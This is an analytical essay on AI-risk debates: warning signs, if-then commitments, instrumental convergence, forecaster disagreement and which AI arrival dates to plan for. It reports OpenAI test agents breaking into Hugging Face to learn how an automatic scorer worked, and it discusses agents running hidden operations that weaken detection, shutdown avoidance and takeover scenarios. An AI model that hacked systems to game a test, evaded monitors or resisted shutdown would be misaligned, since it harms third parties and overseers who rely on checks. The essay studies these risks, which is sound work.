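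In its suit, California seeks $2,500 from each of two defendants for every proven violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the total would be $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. Courts can count violations in other ways, though, and California also wants the company to give up any profits from the alleged conduct. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the fines.

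These responses are evidence against Yudkowsky's most pessimistic claim, that people who wait for a sign will keep waiting whatever happens. But he was right that no sign would produce general agreement, and anyone waiting for everyone to be convinced would not have acted in July.

### How much time the warning left

Whether the July warning came early enough depends on how long the work takes. OpenAI announced its new safeguards about five weeks after it discovered what had happened. Work that takes weeks or months can start after a warning like this one and still be ready in time under almost every forecast.

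If legislators began in November 2026 and needed two years to pass a law and hire people to enforce it, the chance that AI would outdo every human expert before they finished is around 20% on Erdil's forecast and above 50% on Kokotajlo's.

Cotra sees even less time. She judged the incident to be more than halfway from the cheating seen six months earlier to a full AI takeover. Within another six months, she thought, agents would probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company, which could then recruit newer models and weaken the systems meant to find it. She doesn't predict a takeover in six months, and her "halfway" estimate is an impression, not a measurement. Even if agents could run such an operation, they might never attempt it.

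She also doubts that another warning will be as clear. The July agents made little effort to fool human investigators because they were concentrating on the automatic scorer. More capable agents could be better at hiding what they did, and companies could play down what they find. Signs of danger might then become harder to see as the danger grows, which would undermine a plan to wait for a clear warning.

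Outside investigators could make warning signs easier to see. METR wants independent researchers to investigate the causes of serious incidents, including whether particular training runs encouraged the behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that a full inquiry could take weeks or months, far longer than the six days METR and Redwood had. One reader who commented on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* criticised OpenAI's restrictive terms. The reader wanted investigators to have access like that of the US board that investigates transport accidents, and wanted the law to require companies to provide it if they wouldn't do so voluntarily.

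### Deciding in advance what will count as a warning

The January 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review chaired by Yoshua Bengio and backed by about 30 governments, describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. Governments that act on weak evidence may adopt measures that turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for strong evidence, a sudden advance may leave them unprepared or make some protection impossible.

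A common compromise is a commitment that takes effect only when AI gains a stated capability. In a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Holden Karnofsky called these "if-then commitments". For example, a company might promise that if a model can talk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the company will not release it until users can no longer get that help. People who disagree about timelines can support the same rule, since someone who thinks the capability is 30 years away expects the rule to impose almost no burden until then.

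This is close to what Grace means by building an alarm. People argue about the threshold while nothing is at stake, so they don't have to decide whether to worry when AI crosses it. *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) proposes a way to choose the thresholds. Experts list the milestones on the way to transformative AI and draw a diagram of which ones depend on which. A milestone that many others depend on makes a good early warning. Etzioni drew up his list alone, and some of the abilities he chose would probably appear only near the end of the path to transformative AI.

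The events of 2026 exposed two weaknesses in such rules. One is that legislators can set the threshold too high. California and New York require large AI companies to report critical safety incidents, but according to Booth, the laws cover only incidents that risk more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI had no legal duty to disclose the July attack. Alex Bores, who sponsored the New York law, said that the legislature first passed a version that would have required disclosure, but that the governor signed a weaker one after companies lobbied against the original.

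Companies can also be slow to say that they have crossed a line. METR, for example, doubted whether Anthropic's models were still below its early warning threshold. Platformer reports that safety experts took the Hugging Face attack as a sign that OpenAI's models had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in OpenAI's framework. The 2025 version of that framework commits OpenAI to halt further development at this level until it has specified adequate safeguards. Rules like this need someone outside the company to judge when they apply, because the company is the one that would have to stop.

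Even a well-chosen threshold with an independent judge doesn't shorten the safety research. Suppose a company promises not to train models above a certain level until it can check whether they are hiding their goals. If it starts the research only when it reaches that level, and the research takes four years, it must halt for four years while its competitors continue. It could avoid the halt by starting the research now, or by setting the threshold four years ahead of the danger, which would require a good forecast.

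## Whether the alternative to early work is catastrophe

If a company reaches a dangerous level of AI before its safety research is ready, it can stop or carry on. Writers disagree about what would happen if it carried on. Some expect human extinction, some see a serious gamble, and others think people would find and correct the faults, much as they have with cars and computer networks.

### Three versions of the either-or

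Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that if anyone creates a superintelligence with methods like today's, it will kill everyone. Developers train an AI until it behaves well rather than writing its goals line by line, and nobody can tell which goals it has picked up on the way. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to human evolution, in which people acquired a taste for sugar because it supplies energy but later invented sweeteners that supply none.

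Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence with goals that nobody chose would want the resources people live on and would outwit anyone who tried to stop it, so developers would get only one attempt. Engineers have a similar problem with a space probe, which they can test on the ground but can't fetch back after launch. Yudkowsky and Soares are much less sure about the date. They could be right even if takeoff were slow, because an AI might behave well for years while it was too weak to defeat humans.

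A second view is that catastrophe is less likely than survival but likely enough to matter. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2026) reports that Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027*, puts the chance of AI wiping out humanity between one in five and one in three. At those odds, even a modest cut in the risk would be very valuable.

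In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, which would leave time to correct mistakes. If they are right, early work would be useful, but survival would not depend on finishing it by a certain date.

| Version | Takeoff | Second attempt | What AI does by default |
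|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe is nearly certain without a solution | Any speed, if superintelligence comes before the solution | None | Takes all the power its goals call for, at the cost of human lives |
| Catastrophe is likely enough to be worth preventing | A real chance that it takes months or a few years | Uncertain | May seek power on a dangerous scale |
| People can repair harms as they appear | Slow, with decades before AI has great influence | Many | Fails in visible, limited ways, so people withdraw and redesign it |

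A rough calculation shows how confident defenders of the first version must be. For catastrophe to happen, AI must far outstrip people before the safety work is done, then seek power on a catastrophic scale, and then succeed without anyone being able to stop or reverse it. The overall risk is the product of the three probabilities, each estimated assuming the earlier steps have happened. If each step has a 98% chance, the risk is 94%. At 60% each, it is 22%, and at 10% each, it is 0.1%. If even one step has only a 50% chance, the overall risk can't be above 50%.

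The same arithmetic explains why reasonable people can reach such different estimates. Answers of 60% and 10% differ sixfold at each step, but when the steps are multiplied together, the results differ more than 200-fold.

### How quickly AI could gain power

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish improving AI from using it. A company may invent a better method in months, but somebody then has to build products from it, and people have to change how they work. Electricity did little for American productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners did not gain much from it until they had redesigned their buildings and reorganised their staff.

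AI spreads even more slowly where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 uses of algorithms to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime, and found that most used decades-old statistical methods. Complicated models can fail in ways that testing misses. The software company Epic's tool for predicting sepsis did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

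"AI as Normal Technology" also gives little weight to figures for how many people have tried AI. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

The AI Futures Project replies that these examples come from the most cautious users, while the boldest will set the pace. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without a decision by their hospitals, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Both surveys count users instead of hours, the weakness Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out. The AI Futures Project answers that hours are a poor measure of influence, because an official could get a whole tariff policy from a chatbot in one sitting.

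Its better argument is about who has to adopt AI for the danger to arise. In *AI 2027*, the users who matter most are AI companies, politicians and their staff, and the armed forces. An AI company can use its newest model for research without a regulator's permission, and its staff already know how to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor say they leave military AI out of their analysis because much of it is secret and it needs separate treatment. That is a large omission, because rival armies have unusually strong reasons to adopt a risky technology before it is ready.

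AI's small effect on the economy so far supports Narayanan and Kapoor, but slow adoption protects people only from the dangers of AI in wide use. They think most risks come from deploying AI rather than developing it. However, the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were still being tested inside OpenAI.

Other sceptics doubt that AI can become powerful enough to take over. Pinker argues that every intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful sense in which AI could be more intelligent than people using AI. They predict that AI will never be much better than teams of trained people at forecasting elections or persuading people to act against their own interests.

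Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, answers that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, and that some later model will be more intelligent than people in the same sense. The AI Futures Project makes this point by joking that nobody can say whether a long, thin snake is larger than a person, but a jumbo jet certainly is. Alexander accepts that progress will level off eventually, but sees no good reason to expect that just below human level.

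Alexander's reply is convincing about the ceiling, but less so about whether AI would pass human level quickly or whether greater intelligence would soon bring greater power. Pinker's point about experiments still applies to any plan that needs factories, new weapons or untested biology.

### Whether people would get a second attempt

Philosophers often illustrate the danger with an AI that is told to make paperclips and uses up the whole world to do so. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that nobody would give such a system control of anything important. A robot that broke traffic laws or stole when someone sent it to buy paperclips would soon be sent back for repair. Organisations give a machine more responsibility only after it has done well with less, so an AI that took orders too literally would fail early, while the damage was small.

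An AI that behaved well only until it had enough power would pass those early tests. Narayanan and Kapoor regard this as an engineering problem, though an important one. Developers can look inside a model and use other AI systems to help detect deception. They can also add several layers of defence outside the model. Email filters, secure browsers and staff training stop fraudulent messages whether a person or an AI wrote them, and much the same defences would hinder an AI acting on its own.

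The AI Futures Project agrees that such controls are valuable while AI is close to human level, because they buy time for something better, but it doubts that they would hold against a superintelligence. A good password protects people from ordinary criminals, but an intelligence agency facing a determined foreign service also needs to know that its own staff are loyal. The group says it wants to be ready for a world in which people get "exactly one chance to handle the biggest risk of all".

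The group also doubts that companies are as careful as the paperclip reply assumes. In 2025 Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, called itself "MechaHitler" after an update that the group says was untested. The company took Grok down briefly and then restored it.

The July attack partly supports each side. OpenAI got a second attempt, but its response took weeks, unlike the immediate shutdown in Narayanan and Kapoor's robot example, and these agents were hardly trying to hide from people. The first two versions differ from the third on how long a response would take if the agents were trying to hide, which can't be determined from the July attack.

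Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience, which means preparing society to absorb shocks and limit the damage. Their examples include early warning systems, whistleblower protection, mandatory incident reporting and better defences for computer networks. They reject nonproliferation, their term for rules that restrict powerful AI to a few approved developers. They argue that such rules would be hard to enforce because the knowledge is already widespread, and that they would leave society dependent on a handful of companies whose models might leak or fail.

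They restated this position in 2026 in reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) had asked whether AI was normal. He agreed with them about jobs but thought the risks abnormal enough to justify keeping some products off the market. Their reply, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, concedes that slow adoption offers no protection against misuse, since criminals can use AI without first reorganising a company. The risk of misuse depends on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more.

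They point out that software has for years been far better than unaided people at finding security flaws, and that defenders gained most from it. But they also recall that 15-year-olds could bring down leading online shops in the early days of the internet. They don't expect the change to AI to be smooth by default, and say schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides on the original essay, Narayanan sums up preparation for catastrophic risks as "We have work to do but we're on track." The 2026 essay is less optimistic, calling the US government's record on resilience underwhelming and warning that governments that neglect resilience may be forced into harsher and less effective measures. So even the most reassuring of the three versions depends on work that people have mostly not yet done.

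### Whether AI would seek power by default

Defenders of the first two versions need a reason to think that AI would try to take over. Many rely on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different aims will want the same means, such as money, computing power and not being switched off. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the usual defences of this idea fall well short of what the argument needs. He distinguishes three claims:

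1. Power would help many kinds of agent achieve their goals.
2. Many kinds of agent would therefore pursue power.
3. They would pursue so much of it that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

Only the last claim implies catastrophe, and it doesn't follow from the other two. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. For the last claim to hold, an AI would have to care so little about people that it would accept the loss of their whole future to achieve its goals.

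One argument for expecting catastrophe is that training often goes wrong. Researchers rewarded one simple agent for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, and it put a bucket over its head. Another agent, trained to open chests with keys, collected keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad accepts that mistakes like these will continue and that some will escape notice. But he says the examples come mostly from very simple systems, and that language models understand what people mean. When he asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly, it refused to give everyone tumours to speed up research.

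This is weak evidence about how an AI would act. A model can explain why something is wrong and still do it when a task rewards it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face could presumably have explained why people shouldn't break into other companies' computers. They are an example of the second claim, since they sought access and information nobody had given them, but not of the third, because most of them were trying to find out how a test was scored.

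The other argument is mathematical. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues published theorems about an agent that moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. They define the power of a state *s* as

power(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of (best total reward obtainable from *s* − reward in *s* itself)

Here γ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much the agent values later rewards compared with immediate ones. The average is over all the rewards the agent might have. A state has high power if an agent starting there could do well under many goals. Turner and colleagues proved that states with more options have at least as much power under most ways of shuffling the rewards among the states, and that keeping options open tends to be the best policy. Being switched off leaves no options, so the agent does better to avoid it under most shuffles.

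For example, an AI might be able to either switch itself off or enter a room with two places where it can stay, and care only about where it ends up. There are six ways to rank these three outcomes from best to worst, and switching off is best in two of them. If the room had nine places, switching off would be best in only a tenth of the rankings.

Thorstad's first objection is that avoiding shutdown falls far short of disempowering humanity, and power in this sense is as useful to an AI whose goal is to save the whales as to one whose goal is to rule. The second is that counting states gives odd results. Suppose developers replace the off state with "Dreamland", 100 connected states in which the AI does nothing but count sheep. In the example with two places in the room, the AI would choose Dreamland in 100 cases out of 102. Either developers could remove the danger with this trick, or a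 sensible AI would treat all the sheep-counting states as much the same, in which case counting states doesn't predict what it will do.

Thorstad's last objection, that training doesn't shuffle rewards at random, is the most damaging. He would rather help an old lady across the road than rob her. A random shuffle could have reversed those preferences, but that doesn't mean he only just escaped becoming a robber. Estimating how likely a dangerous AI is requires studying what training does to its goals.

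If Thorstad is right, instrumental convergence alone can't make catastrophe nearly certain. Yudkowsky and Soares also argue from the unpredictability of training, and his reply to that is mainly that current language models behave sensibly. The claim he attacks is also stronger than his opponents may need, because it covers a wide range of agents and a catastrophe might require only one. If 50 powerful systems each had an independent 2% chance of attempting a takeover, the chance that at least one would try is 64%. The other 49 might stop it, but that returns to the question of whether people would get a second attempt.

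### Acting on a danger nobody can measure

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that further research could settle whether it is. Early in 2025, for example, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and more measurements resolved the question. They think nuclear war is different because no amount of observation will tell anyone whether it is coming. They also object to basing policy on estimates of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe. An insurer can count past car accidents and a poker player can calculate the odds, but nobody has comparable records or models for AI.

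The AI Futures Project replies that the odds of nuclear war are hardly more certain. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 at 16% or less, and another quarter put it at 40% or more. The project also recalls the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. In March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen described two camps. One saw cases growing exponentially and expected a disaster. The other doubted this because the world usually changes slowly and the forecast needed assumptions that nobody had yet confirmed. The doubters were wrong, although the rule they followed is often reliable.

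Cowen argued in 2023 that nobody could foresee where AI would lead and that people should go ahead with it. Alexander replied that not knowing the outcome is no reason to expect a safe one. The AI Futures Project's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, which Alexander helped write, likewise criticizes people who are very uncertain about a danger and then act as if they were certain of safety.

That is a good answer to anyone who would do nothing, but Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that help whichever view of AI turns out to be right. The AI Futures Project supports many of the same policies, including transparency rules, incident reporting and international cooperation, and calls the two men "maybe 75% allies". Their own asteroid example is also a good argument for early work. If research can show whether the danger is real, people should want the result before they have to decide what to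 do about it. Alexander's point applies to the pessimists too, since someone who doesn't know the outcome can't be nearly certain that it will be extinction.

The philosopher Dan Williams breaks the view he doubts into three predictions: AI will soon do most of the work of improving AI, this will quickly produce superintelligence, and superintelligence will transform the world shortly afterwards. Each prediction covers the direction, speed and scale of change. Williams thinks the best sceptical arguments, including those of Pinker and Narayanan, show at most that the changes will be slower, more uneven and less extreme than predicted. Tadepalli's doubts about superintelligence in 2027 are of this kind. Williams adds that none of these arguments is decisive, so sceptics have to allow that the other side might be right, and he thinks that possibility should weigh heavily in collective decisions.

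If the same future arrived more slowly, the third version would become somewhat more likely and the first two less likely, because people would have more time to notice and correct failures. Safety work would still be needed. Thorstad's critique doesn't fit Williams's description so well, though. Williams has in mind a move towards more capable and more influential AI, and someone could be right about that but wrong about what goals such AI would have.

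### What 22 forecasters disagreed about

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a project in April and May 2023 in which the Forecasting Research Institute brought together people who disagreed about the danger from AI and asked them to find out why. The 11 "concerned" participants were experts recommended by staff at the funder, Open Philanthropy, and by others in the effective altruism movement. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters and the other two were experts. Both groups read, argued and made forecasts over eight weeks. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical concerned participant spent 31.

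They forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The strict definition required either human extinction or a collapse that left fewer than a million people, or a tiny world economy, for at least a million years.

| Median forecast | Concerned group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
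| AI better than people in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

Participants' views barely changed, and some of the change had nothing to do with the discussions. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said this was because politicians and the public had begun to take notice of AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to be why they still disagreed.

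The participants also looked for questions that events would answer by 2030 and whose answers would bring the groups closer together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI could do things such as copy itself and avoid shutdown. On average, Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

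The groups largely agreed that AI would overtake people at most cognitive work this century, but they disagreed about what would follow. The concerned group expected AI to displace humans by 2045, while the sceptics expected humans to stay in control for four more centuries. Rosenberg and colleagues report that the concerned group placed most of its probability of disaster before 2100 and the sceptics spread theirs more evenly over the next thousand years.

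The thousand-year question covered more outcomes than the one about 2100, so the answers don't show that the groups differed only about the date. It included a 50% fall in the human population and a world in which average well-being dropped below 4 out of 10. If the sceptics had spread their 30% evenly over the thousand years, about 2.3 percentage points would have fallen before 2100, which is about 19 times their forecast for existential catastrophe by then. Part of that gap must come from the broader definition or from a belief that the first decades are safer than later ones, but the figures don't show how much each contributes.

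Rosenberg and colleagues also found disagreements that agreeing on a timeline would not settle. The groups differed on how often AI would develop goals that might lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group pointed to the many large mammals that died out after humans arrived.

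Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, reached a similar result with a different method. They used language models to break down the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast and compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic conclusions about existential risk. In 82% of the pairs, the two conclusions were inconsistent with each other. The disagreements came mainly from forecasts and beliefs about cause and effect, and much less from values. Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer who thinks the danger is overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks nobody can control superintelligence indefinitely, both regard extinction as unacceptable. Among other things, they disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from its failures.

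Both studies therefore suggest that a good part of the dispute is about timing, but mostly the timing of events after advanced AI arrives. Expecting advanced AI to arrive ten years earlier would not by itself move a reader from one group to the other.

The 2023 forecasts may also be out of date. The sceptics gave little weight to long theoretical arguments but said that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would change their minds, and the July attack was roughly that. Their estimates might not change much, however. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a sceptic who would move from 1% to 3.4% if an important warning sign appeared.

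### Which arguments need the either-or

Suppose there is a 25% chance that AI arrives in the decisive window, and that early work would then halve the risk. Starting early would reduce the risk by 2.5 percentage points under the concerned group's estimate of 20%, and by 0.015 points under the sceptics' estimate of 0.12%. The second reduction is about 170 times smaller but may still justify a cheap research programme. One sceptic in the project wrote that "both forecasts easily cross the threshold of being 'too damn high'", so a 1% risk and a 25% risk called for the same response.

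More expensive measures are justified only by a greater danger. Suppose a long halt to AI development removed all of the risk, twice as much as the research, but cost 200 times as much. The risk would have to be 100 times as high for the halt to break even, so if the research broke even at 0.12%, the halt would break even at 12%. On these invented costs, even a halt could be justified when catastrophe is unlikely. Narayanan and Kapoor would object that the halt might add risks of its own by concentrating power, and that nobody knows the numbers.

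The philosopher William MacAskill criticised Yudkowsky and Soares's book, but in a comment on *A reply to MacAskill on "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* he said it would be "extremely valuable to have the option to slow down AI development".

Near-certainty of catastrophe is necessary for the narrower claim that governments should ban superintelligence, almost whatever the consequences, and that no partial protection is worth relying on. That claim is a poor argument for most early safety work, because if only a complete solution helps, better tests and stronger monitoring are useful only as steps towards one or as ways to gain time. People who accept the second version have more reason to value such work for its own sake.

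The third version also has deadlines, though for different work. Narayanan and Kapoor say that models anyone can download are only months behind the best closed ones. A hospital that waits until a leading company announces a dangerous new hacking ability may therefore have only months to repair its systems before criminals can use it too.

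## Which arrival dates to plan for

Most safety work suits some arrival dates for dangerous AI better than others. A one-year research project suits an early date, while a new university department suits a late one. Some work is useful whatever the date, such as securing a hospital's computers.

Some people who work on AI safety recommend acting as if timelines are short, even if they probably aren't. They reason that slower work can wait if AI comes late, but work that would help with an early arrival has to happen now. They also expect that if AI comes early, it will be more dangerous and fewer people will be working on the problem, so each person's effort would matter more.

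### Probability times leverage

Leverage is how much good a given effort does if a particular timeline turns out to be true. To compare two plans, a planner multiplies each plan's leverage at each possible date by the probability of that date, then adds up the results:

value of a plan = sum over all dates of (probability of the date × leverage of the plan at that date)

Suppose a team can choose between a quick project, which helps only if AI arrives within five years, and a slow one, which helps only if it arrives later. The chance of an early arrival is 20%. If AI arrives late, the slow project cuts the risk of catastrophe by 0.2 percentage points, so its expected reduction is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 points. An early arrival is a quarter as likely as a late one, so to match that, the quick project would have to cut the risk by four times as much, or 0.8 points, if AI arrives early.

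The comparison changes if the team can do the quick project first and the slow one afterwards. Suppose the delay reduces the slow project's value by a quarter, to 0.12 points. The quick project then only has to make up the lost 0.04, which it does if it cuts the risk by 0.2 points in the early scenario. It now needs no more leverage than the slow project. If the delay didn't reduce the slow project's value at all, the team should do the quick one first, however little it achieved.

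The argument for acting as if timelines are short therefore depends heavily on how much slow work loses by starting later. A study of a narrow question may lose very little, but a movement that grows by 20% a year will be about 30% smaller at every later date if it starts two years late. Ord's essay for Forethought gives the example of Giving What We Can, which he and William MacAskill launched in 2009 to encourage people to donate much of their income to charity. More than 10,000 people have since joined.

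tlevin's career example shows how much leverage can matter. Planning for a spread of arrival dates had made the two-year master's degree look slightly better than starting work at once. tlevin then replaces arrival dates with the dates of the most important decisions about AI, because some of those decisions will come after advanced AI arrives. For example, if people avoid catastrophe, they will still have to decide how to use AI's capabilities.

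tlevin takes estimates of when the important decisions will be made from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. Greenblatt gives about a 25% chance that AI will fully automate AI research by September 2028, but places only 15% of the important decisions before 2029. tlevin then multiplies each period's share of the decisions by an estimate of leverage and scales the results to add up to 100%.

| Period | Share of important decisions | Leverage | Share after weighting |
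|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029 to 2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033 to 2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

The degree takes up 2027 and 2028, then makes the student 40% more effective until 2036. Without the leverage column, the student misses 15% of the decisions but is 40% more effective on another 45%, a gain of 18%, so the degree is slightly better than starting work. With leverage included, the student loses 44% and gains 17%, so the student should start work immediately.

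tlevin warns that these multipliers may be totally wrong. He adapted them from an internal survey at the funder Coefficient Giving, which had asked a slightly different question. For this decision, though, the exact multiplier hardly matters. On the same rough arithmetic, the degree loses whenever work before 2029 has more than 1.2 times the leverage of work in the following eight years.

### Why early arrival might give more leverage

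tlevin condenses Greenblatt's reasons for expecting more leverage on short timelines to two. One is neglectedness, since a later arrival would give governments and others more time to take up the problem. The other is that people can aim their work better, because they probably already know which companies will build the AI, roughly how they will do it and which politicians will be in office.

The greater danger of an early arrival is a less reliable reason to plan for one. A high risk leaves more to reduce, but it can also mean that effort achieves little. Suppose a project halves the odds of catastrophe. If the risk is 50%, the odds fall from 1:1 to 1:2 and the risk falls to 33%, a cut of 17 points. If the risk is 95%, halving the odds lowers it only to about 90%. Someone who thinks an early arrival would almost certainly end in disaster may therefore do more good by preparing for a later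 one.

Acting as if timelines are short can also do harm if they turn out to be long. In *Import AI 405*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) separates "no regret" actions, which are useful whenever powerful AI arrives, from those that people would regret if it came late. Until then, he had advocated only "no regret" actions, such as independent testing of AI models, better monitoring of AI's effects on the economy and stronger security at AI companies. He thought these would almost certainly not be enough if powerful systems arrived in late 2026 or 2027.

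More drastic measures could help in that case, but they have drawbacks. Extreme security would make life unpleasant for a company's staff, who might later abandon it. Compulsory testing before release would slow development and could provoke a political backlash. Clark saw an early sign of such a backlash in the fight over California's safety bill SB 1047. If dramatic warnings about a particular misuse didn't come true, people might ignore later warnings.

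These drawbacks weaken the claim that people can always do the long-timeline work later, because a backlash might make that work harder. If AI has a 20% chance of arriving early, and a measure cuts risk by 1 point if it does but adds 0.25 points if it arrives late, the expected benefit and harm cancel out (0.2 × 1 = 0.8 × 0.25).

### Forethought's three scenarios

The usual argument for focusing on short timelines considers only how much people can reduce the risk of an AI takeover. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (January 2026), a rough research note with estimates by Mia Taylor and MacAskill, also considers how good the future would be if people avoided a takeover. It compares three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research.

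- **End of 2027.** One of today's leading American companies probably gets there first. Better software drives a very fast takeoff, governments have adopted little AI, and no binding international agreements exist.
- **End of 2035.** The United States probably still leads, but China might, and other companies or a government project may have overtaken today's leaders. People have had a decade to get used to AI at least as capable as today's.
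- **End of 2045.** China and the United States are about equally likely to lead. Takeoff is probably slower, and safety researchers may be able to use large amounts of human-level AI labour while it happens.

Forethought then distinguishes two ways to improve the long-term future. People can make an AI takeover less likely, or they can make the future better if no takeover happens, for instance by preventing someone from using AI to stage a coup. The value of each depends on how well things go with the other:

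value of reducing takeover risk = cut in the risk × value of the future without a takeover

value of improving the future = rise in that value × chance of avoiding a takeover

Taylor and MacAskill assume that nearly all the value of a future without a takeover depends on reaching a "near-best" future. To estimate that value, they give the chance that humanity clears each of four obstacles, assuming it has cleared the earlier ones, and multiply the four chances. Each cell below gives Taylor's estimate, then MacAskill's.

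| Step | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people don't end up controlling nearly everything | 76%, 80.1% | 80%, 86.5% | 75%, 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe, such as a war or engineered pandemic | 97%, 98.5% | 96%, 97% | 95%, 95.5% |
| Enough people with good enough values have power | 57%, 16% | 65%, 19.5% | 55%, 13.7% |
| They reflect well and can bargain with people who have other values | 50%, 34.5% | 55%, 41.6% | 40%, 40.1% |
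| Published result | 0.21, 0.044 | 0.27, 0.068 | 0.14, 0.043 |

Taylor's results are several times MacAskill's, but only the ratios between dates matter for choosing which to plan for. The future is worth 29% more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 scenario on Taylor's figures and 54% more on MacAskill's, which the note rounds to 30–50%. If the two dates are equally likely, cutting takeover risk by 1 percentage point in the 2035 scenario does as much good as cutting it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario.

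Forethought thinks researchers and policy specialists who already know the field should concentrate on the shorter timelines, because they can start today and there will be no time to train many others if AI comes soon. Their work would still be useful if AI came later, since it would also build a research community that could move on to other problems.

If AI research is fully automated by 2027, funders would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars on new projects in time. By 2035 they could have built up organisations gradually, and they might be able to pay for thousands of AI researchers. The effective altruism movement, which supplies much of the money and staff for this work, has grown by 10–25% a year, and eight more years at that rate would multiply its resources by between two and six. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, a note reposted on the movement's forum,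 bases the range partly on 24% annual growth in committed money, excluding funds from FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022.

For work on improving the future, the note tentatively favours planning for the longest timelines. A takeover seems less likely if AI comes late, because more people will have worked on preventing one and takeoff will probably be slower. The note leaves open whether people could improve the future more in 2045 than in 2027. They would understand the problem better by 2045, but safety researchers would probably have less influence over the AI's developers.

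### Which inputs are judgement calls

Most of the 30–50% comes from the least certain numbers in the table. The first two rows alone would make 2035 only 4% better than 2027 on Taylor's estimates and 6% better on MacAskill's. The rest comes from the two rows about values and reflection. Taylor calls the numbers in both rows "illegible guesses", and MacAskill is particularly unsure about the last row.

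The disadvantage of a 2045 arrival depends heavily on MacAskill's judgement that a decisive Chinese lead would be more dangerous than an American one. He puts the risk of extreme concentration of power at about 50% if China gains a decisive lead over every other country, and at 10–20% if the United States does. He gives a 60% chance that some country gains such a lead on the long timeline. If the risk were 10–20% whichever country led, the chance of avoiding extreme concentration in 2045 would be 88–94% instead of 80%.

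Taylor's arithmetic also seems to contain a small error. The four estimates for 2045 multiply to about 0.16, not 0.14, so the advantage of 2035 over 2045 is about 75% instead of the published 93%. The error does not affect the comparison between 2027 and 2035.

Taylor and MacAskill had expected the future to be worth most on long timelines, and they say a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have put short timelines first. The calculation is therefore too fragile to base a career on. Its more durable result is that anyone choosing which dates to plan for has to estimate how valuable success would be as well as how likely it is.

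### Hedging without betting everything

Ord recommends hedging, which means giving early arrival somewhat more attention than its probability alone would justify, because the world is least prepared for it. He thinks governments, universities and civil society hedge too little. People who already work on AI safety hedge strongly, and he worries that they may have gone further and begun to bet on an early date.

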